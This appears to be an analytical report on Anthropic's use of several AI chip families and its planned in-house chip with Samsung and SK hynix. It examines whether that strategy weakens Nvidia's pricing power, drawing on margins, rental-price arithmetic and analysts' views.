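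Ordinary tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a circuit's possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible input pairs, and a computer that tried a billion billion pairs every second would need about ten trillion years to check them all. A proof can cover every pair at once, but engineers have to state exactly what the circuit should do and often guide the software towards a proof.

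The task suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether a proof is valid or whether a reported fault appears in simulation. A model can still prove the wrong thing if the specification leaves out a case, so human engineers need to check the specification too. Finding faults early matters more for chips than for kernels, because the foundry can't patch a finished processor. It may have to make a new set of masks, the templates for the circuit patterns, and manufacture the chip again, which takes months.

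The job posting describes what Anthropic hoped Claude would do, not a chip Claude had helped finish. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that the company later presented these skills to prospective shareholders. At the time, Anthropic was still finding out how much of an advantage they provided.

### Samsung, SK hynix and the timetable

Samsung's role rests on press reports. In early July, The Information reported that Samsung might manufacture the chip. On 14 July, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* that Samsung's foundry had reportedly won the contract to make it with its 2-nanometer process.

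The partnership would make sense for both companies. Samsung runs a foundry, packages chips and makes HBM, so it could handle every important step without TSMC. Its foundry business has been losing money, and Zafar's sources expect the deal to help it recover. Anthropic might therefore get more attention there than as a new TSMC customer. But Samsung's foundry is much smaller than TSMC's, and Park reports that Tesla is also interested in the 2-nanometer process.

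Anthropic has also asked the memory maker SK hynix to help supply its chip production, SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won said in July (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI chips, SK chair says*). *From models to chips* (Yu, 2026) adds that the discussions covered early design planning and the purchase of key components. A second source of HBM would make the chip less dependent on Samsung.

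The timing is uncertain. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to design Jalapeño, an inference chip presented in June 2026, and SiliconANGLE attributes the speed to their use of AI. If Anthropic started in August and worked as fast, it would finish the design around May 2027. The foundry would then need several months to make the first samples, and engineers would have to test them, fix any faults and prepare Claude to run on the chip. Getting a few racks working by the end of 2027 would be quick, and large-scale use is more likely in 2028 or later.

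### How much the chip could reduce the dependence

Memorandum argues that a company's control over its own design ends "at the factory door", because it still needs wafers, packaging and HBM from others. This objection is strong for a chip made by TSMC, because it would only add another design to the same production lines. It is weaker for one made by Samsung, which would give Anthropic processors from a different foundry in a different country.

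In the earlier example, adding a fifth chip, made by Samsung and with an independent 5% chance of failing, would cut the chance that all five fail from 2% to about 0.1%. But Anthropic would still be badly short of chips if TSMC stopped. If Anthropic's own design made up a tenth of its planned deliveries, it would receive only that tenth. Samsung couldn't quickly replace the rest, because the other designers would be asking for the same capacity, and moving an existing chip to another foundry means redoing much of its physical design.

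The chip would help less with memory. Samsung might set aside some of its own HBM for Anthropic, but other customers already want that supply. TSMC and Samsung also both depend on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. For the next few years, securing HBM and having chips delivered early would probably reduce Anthropic's exposure to a stoppage more than designing a fifth accelerator would.

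## Whether the strategy weakens Nvidia's pricing power

Of the four chip designers, Nvidia probably has the most to lose if AI companies can switch chips easily. Its gross margin was about 75% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, and within about a day Business Insider reported that analysts thought Anthropic's use of several chip families could weaken Nvidia's pricing power in the long run.

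### The analysts' views

According to 凤凰网's summary of an article, Patrick Moorhead said that a customer that can move work among four platforms negotiates from a very different position than one that can't. He didn't expect Anthropic to give up Nvidia's chips, and pointed out that it was still spending billions of dollars on them.

His argument holds only if Anthropic can move work between chip families, other capacity is available when it negotiates, some of its spending is still uncommitted, and Nvidia would rather cut its price than lose the work.

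Ashish Nadkarni, of the market research firm IDC, said that using several kinds of chips makes Anthropic less vulnerable to swings in the supply of Nvidia chips. Gil Luria thought other large companies, such as OpenAI, might be doing the same, but that smaller ones might not find it worth the effort and investment. Brad Gastwirth, who runs research at Circular Technology, saw no major threat to Nvidia in the short term. He said that more choice for customers doesn't remove Nvidia's advantages in performance, networking and software.

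### How a rival chip limits the price

Suppose an Nvidia chip does *n* units of work an hour. A rival chip rents for *p* dollars an hour and does *m* units, and moving the work to it costs *s* dollars per unit. The most a customer should then pay for an hour on the Nvidia chip is

*n* × (*p* / *m* + *s*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an Nvidia chip does 100 units of work an hour, a rival chip does 70 and rents for $2 an hour, and moving work to the rival costs 0.2 cents per unit. The most a customer would pay for the Nvidia chip is then about $3.06 an hour. If moving became free, that limit would fall only to $2.86. If the rival did 50 units instead of 70, with the original moving cost, the limit would rise to $4.20. If no rival chips were available to rent, the only limit would be the value of the work to the customer.

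Moorhead's argument is mostly about the cost of moving, while Gastwirth's is about the difference in output. Benchmarks support both, depending on the model. AMD's MI355X had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3 by July, so competition from the MI355X tightly limits the B200's price for running that model. On Kimi K2.5, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 was still about five times as fast per GPU as the MI355X, so the MI355X would have to rent for less than a fifth of the price to be competitive.

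The calculation also explains Luria's point. A small company spreads the cost of porting its software to another chip over fewer tokens, so Nvidia can charge it more before the company switches.

Anthropic's use of other chips first limits what the companies that own the GPUs can charge. Anthropic mostly rents Nvidia's chips from Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which bought them at prices Anthropic didn't negotiate. If Anthropic gets a lower rent from Microsoft, Nvidia loses nothing until Microsoft asks for a lower price on its next order or buys fewer GPUs.

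### Whether Anthropic can move the work

Anthropic has served Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs since at least 2025, so it can run inference on any of the three. Whether it can do the same on AMD's chips is less certain, because the three-day port covered only prompt processing for one model.

However, Downing reported that most of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development rather than inference for customers. That work includes rollouts, which are easier to run on other chips, but also training runs, which are hard to move.

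Anthropic can bargain without moving existing work, because negotiations are usually about capacity that a seller will deliver months or years later. If Microsoft asks too much for a block of Rubin GPUs, Anthropic can plan to train its next model on TPUs and leave the current one where it is. The threat to switch is therefore more credible than the difficulty of moving a training run suggests. It is least credible for experimental research, where engineers want software that supports new operations immediately, which Nvidia usually has first.

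### Whether other capacity is available

Anthropic had few alternatives in the third quarter of 2026, when it took $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, probably most of it SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs. It used Nvidia's chips to make up for a shortage of other chips, the opposite of the situation Nadkarni described, in which other chips protect against a shortage of Nvidia's.

The SpaceX agreement gives a rough idea of what Anthropic pays to use Nvidia chips. SpaceX supplied 325,000 of them for $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. That is about $5.27 per chip per hour over a 730-hour month, including the building, power and network. Smaller cloud companies commonly rented out H100s for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025.

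Some of SpaceX's chips are newer and faster than the H100, but that can't easily explain the whole difference. About 220,000 of SpaceX's chips are at Colossus 1, where most are probably H100s and H200s. If those cost $2.50 an hour each, the other 105,000 would have to cost about $11 an hour each. Anthropic therefore probably paid a high price for Nvidia capacity in 2026, even though it could run Claude on other chips.

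More supply could change this quickly. Ken Griffin, founder and chief executive of the hedge fund Citadel, told Bloomberg the week before the filing that GPUs are like airlines because they cost little to run once bought. When there is too much capacity, he said, prices go into free fall.

A GPU that draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about 16 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner with idle GPUs would rather rent them out for 50 cents an hour than switch them off, although 50 cents would never cover the purchase price. Competing owners can therefore push rental prices far below the level that justified building the site.

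A fall in rental prices for one chip family would spread to another only if customers could switch between them. If Anthropic can use both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, Google's spare TPUs compete directly with Microsoft's GPUs. Griffin was warning about excess supply in general, but the risk to Nvidia grows as more customers learn to use other chips.

Lower rents would affect Nvidia later than GPU owners, who have already paid for their chips. A cloud company that expects to rent out a GPU 80% of the time for four years would take in about $84,000 at $3 an hour, or about $56,000 at $2. That revenue has to cover the GPU, the building and the power, so a fall in expected rents sharply reduces what the company can offer Nvidia for its next GPU.

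### Whether the money is still free to move

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon run into the 2030s. Moving work from those companies to Nvidia's chips, or threatening to, would not reduce the payments, so Anthropic can't use that money to bargain.

But these minimums may help Anthropic bargain with the owners of the Nvidia GPUs it rents. If demand for Claude slowed, Anthropic would probably cut those rentals first. From early 2027 it can give SpaceX notice, and SpaceX would then have to offer a better price or find another use for the machines.

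Anthropic has more room to negotiate over its future computing needs. After reading the October version of the filing, Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and concluded that it would still need more capacity. The price and amount of the TPU capacity due from 2028 to 2031 are also partly undecided, as were the terms with AMD on 2 November.

Anthropic's purchases in the summer of 2026 show how it used such an opening. About a month after Anthropic announced the AMD agreement, Reuters reported that it had agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD*. The sum may overlap with contracts already counted, such as Microsoft's, which had a minimum of $44.9 billion in October.

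Either Anthropic still needed Nvidia's chips regardless of what AMD offered, or the AMD agreement helped it get a lower price on Nvidia's chips. Only the price per chip would show which is true, and that price isn't public. But Anthropic clearly treated AMD as an addition to Nvidia rather than a replacement.

### Whether Nvidia would cut its prices

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. The quarter ended the day before the filing came out, so these figures don't reflect any response to it. But they show that a year of growing competition from TPUs, Trainium and AMD had not reduced Nvidia's margin.

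Nvidia expected the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This is not clear evidence of weaker pricing power, because Nvidia had given investors the same range in August, two months before the filing, and blamed the rising price of memory, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*.

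In August, Nvidia said it expected price increases and newer, more profitable products to raise its margin to between 72% and 73% in fiscal 2028, which begins around February 2027. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year. Nvidia is not yet losing its pricing power if it plans to pass higher costs on to its customers.

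The price increases wouldn't have to be large. If a product sells for $100 and its cost rises from $25.20 to $28.50, the margin falls from 74.8% to 71.5%. A price of about $103.60 would raise it to 72.5%. Nvidia may also be able to reach that margin by selling more of the new products, so the margin alone won't show how much it has charged for each chip.

Nvidia forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, assuming no sales of data-center computing products to China. That is 12% more than in the third quarter, but the fourth quarter includes an extra week, so revenue per week would grow only about 4%. Slower growth would be an early sign of weaker demand, although Nvidia could also be limited by how many chips it can get made, and companies often forecast cautiously.

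Nvidia can afford large price cuts. It would make about $7.5 billion of gross profit on $10 billion of orders at its current margin, and $5.5 billion after a 20% discount. If a customer threatens to take those orders elsewhere, the discount is worth giving if the chips would otherwise go unsold, but it costs Nvidia $2 billion if another buyer would pay the full price.

In late 2026, Nvidia could usually find another buyer. A discount that spread to every customer would cost it far more, since 20% of its data-center revenue in the third quarter was $21.5 billion. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep its general prices high and make private concessions to a few customers.

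Nvidia had committed $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer. That is about 13 times the direct cost of everything it sold in the third quarter. The commitments help Nvidia now because they reserve scarce memory and factory capacity that its competitors also want. But if demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't sell at the usual price, which would give it a much stronger reason to offer discounts.

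### Concessions other than price

A chip designer can also compete for a customer by offering financial incentives. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs AMD's GPUs and meets other targets. The share offer works much like a discount for OpenAI, but AMD's list price stays the same.

Nvidia bought $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares at the same price as the public. Insider Monkey's *Nvidia’s Anthropic Investment*, citing Reuters, reports that the two companies were already discussing the purchase in September. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the shares were worth about $11.7 billion. Nvidia therefore made a profit on the shares without lowering the price of its chips.

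Nvidia may be more generous to the companies that supply Anthropic with its chips. Shilov puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, and subtracting the supply commitments suggests about $150 billion for customers. *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026), published in the trade publication Digitimes, takes up the same bargaining argument as Moorhead. Digitimes also reported that Nvidia was considering credit support for Nscale, one of Anthropic's suppliers. Such support lowers the cost of building a site with Nvidia's chips, and some of the saving could reach Anthropic as lower rent. A fall in Nvidia's pricing power could therefore appear as guarantees and loans well before it reduced the company's gross margin.

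Nvidia can also put pressure on Anthropic. In an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes points out that Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips, so it can afford to offer powerful open models cheaply. That could force Anthropic to lower its own prices for simpler work. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, where many developers get open models. Those models also run on other companies' chips, but Nvidia can make sure they run well on its own chips first.

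### Sales of the rival chips

Nvidia's competitors are much smaller by revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, AMD's whole data-center business, including its general-purpose processors, took in $4.3 billion, while Nvidia's took in about $51 billion. Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue had reached $107.6 billion by the third quarter of its fiscal 2027.

Amazon's and Google's chip businesses are harder to compare with Nvidia's. In February 2026, Amazon said that Trainium and Graviton together were bringing in more than $10 billion a year, but most of that comes from renting out machines, whereas Nvidia's revenue comes from selling them. Google doesn't publish separate sales figures for TPUs. Such figures would also leave out the many TPUs that Google uses itself, for example to train Gemini, although these may replace chips it would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

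Nvidia's sales by customer type better indicate that competition. In the latest quarter, it sold $60.1 billion to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Its other data-center customers, including smaller AI clouds and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier. These figures, from secwatch.observer, imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70% and that their share of data-center revenue fell from about 69% to 56%.

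Several hyperscalers design their own chips. In December 2025, Fortune described these efforts as a hedge against Nvidia's dominance and reported that Microsoft planned to rely more on its own chips. The hyperscalers' falling share of Nvidia's sales is consistent with their chips replacing some of Nvidia's GPUs. But renting GPUs from smaller clouds, as Microsoft does, could also lower that share, because Nvidia would count those sales under the smaller clouds. Even if the hyperscalers' own chips explain the whole decline, these customers have the best alternatives to Nvidia and still bought about 70% more from it than a year earlier.

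### Nvidia's share price

Some investors thought the filing was bad news for Nvidia. 24/7 Wall St. called it a direct hit to the optimistic case for the shares, because Anthropic was telling the public that its computing was interchangeable across vendors. That overstates Anthropic's claim. The company says it selects the chip that suits each job, which suggests that the chips are not interchangeable.

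The stock market's reaction is weak evidence of whether the strategy weakens Nvidia's pricing power. The Nasdaq fell 2% on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal suggested that investors were selling other shares because they feared one AI company would take over whole industries, a concern unrelated to chips. Nvidia's investors also had other news to react to, because two days earlier the company had published its first results since Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

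The filing's publication on 26 October would be a better date to examine. Neither 凤凰网 nor 东方财富网 mentions a move in Nvidia's shares in its report on the analysts' views. Anyone looking for a response would first have to subtract the move that the overall market would explain. If Nvidia's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market and the market falls by 2%, a 3% fall in Nvidia would not be evidence of a response to the filing.

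Even a careful calculation could easily miss the filing's effect on Nvidia's share price. Investors had known for a year that Anthropic used three chip families, and about AMD since July, so the price may already have adjusted. Anthropic is also a small part of Nvidia's business. The reported Vera Rubin rental agreement averages $7.5 billion a year, or 1.6% of Nvidia's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and only part of the rent pays for Nvidia's products. Shares like Nvidia's often move by more than 1.6% in a day for no obvious reason. The filing would matter to Nvidia's value mainly if investors concluded that many other customers could also use several chip families.

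### What other AI companies use

Techzine lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies with most of the world's advanced computing power, and says they often combine chips they buy with their own. Martindale likewise says that Anthropic, in planning its own chip, is adopting a strategy already followed by Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google. The table compares Anthropic with four other developers of large models. Their exact shares aren't public, so the second column is a judgment based on known sites and agreements.

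| Company | Main accelerators | Others in use or on order | Own design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Planned |
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU, Trainium; reportedly TPU | Jalapeño, for inference |
| Google | TPU | Nvidia GPU, largely for cloud customers | TPU |
| Meta | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | MTIA |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia GPU | None known on a similar scale | None in large-scale use |

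OpenAI is the closest comparison. It has an agreement with AMD for up to 6 gigawatts, and in February 2026 it agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. According to 东方财富网, OpenAI also reportedly plans to buy Google's AI chips, though the terms aren't known. If it does, it will have access to the same four chip families as Anthropic, plus its own chip. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, so a large investment evidently doesn't stop a customer from turning to other suppliers.

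Meta also agreed in February 2026 to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it rights to buy AMD shares, much like those it gave OpenAI. Both companies are among Nvidia's largest customers. The deals are the clearest sign that having a choice of chips gives an AI company bargaining power, but the concession came from AMD, which is smaller than Nvidia and was trying to win business.

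SpaceXAI, at the other extreme, runs its two large Memphis sites on Nvidia's GPUs, so a problem with Nvidia's software or prices would affect nearly all its work. But when SpaceX had more GPUs than it needed, it could easily rent them to Anthropic. A company that might want to sell spare capacity has a reason to own the chips that most customers can use, which helps Nvidia keep its prices up.

Using several chip families is common, but Anthropic is unusual in relying on Nvidia for a fairly small part of its supply without having a finished chip of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, with TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs sharing the rest. Google depends less on Nvidia, but it spent more than ten years developing the TPU.

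Nvidia thus faces several large customers that can buy elsewhere and can expect better terms when chips become less scarce. Smaller customers have less choice. If Luria is right that supporting several chip families isn't worthwhile for them, Nvidia can give discounts to the largest AI companies and still charge everyone else full price. That would be harder if AI could port software between chips cheaply and reliably, because a small company could test a rival's chip in a few days and ask Nvidia's resellers to match the price.
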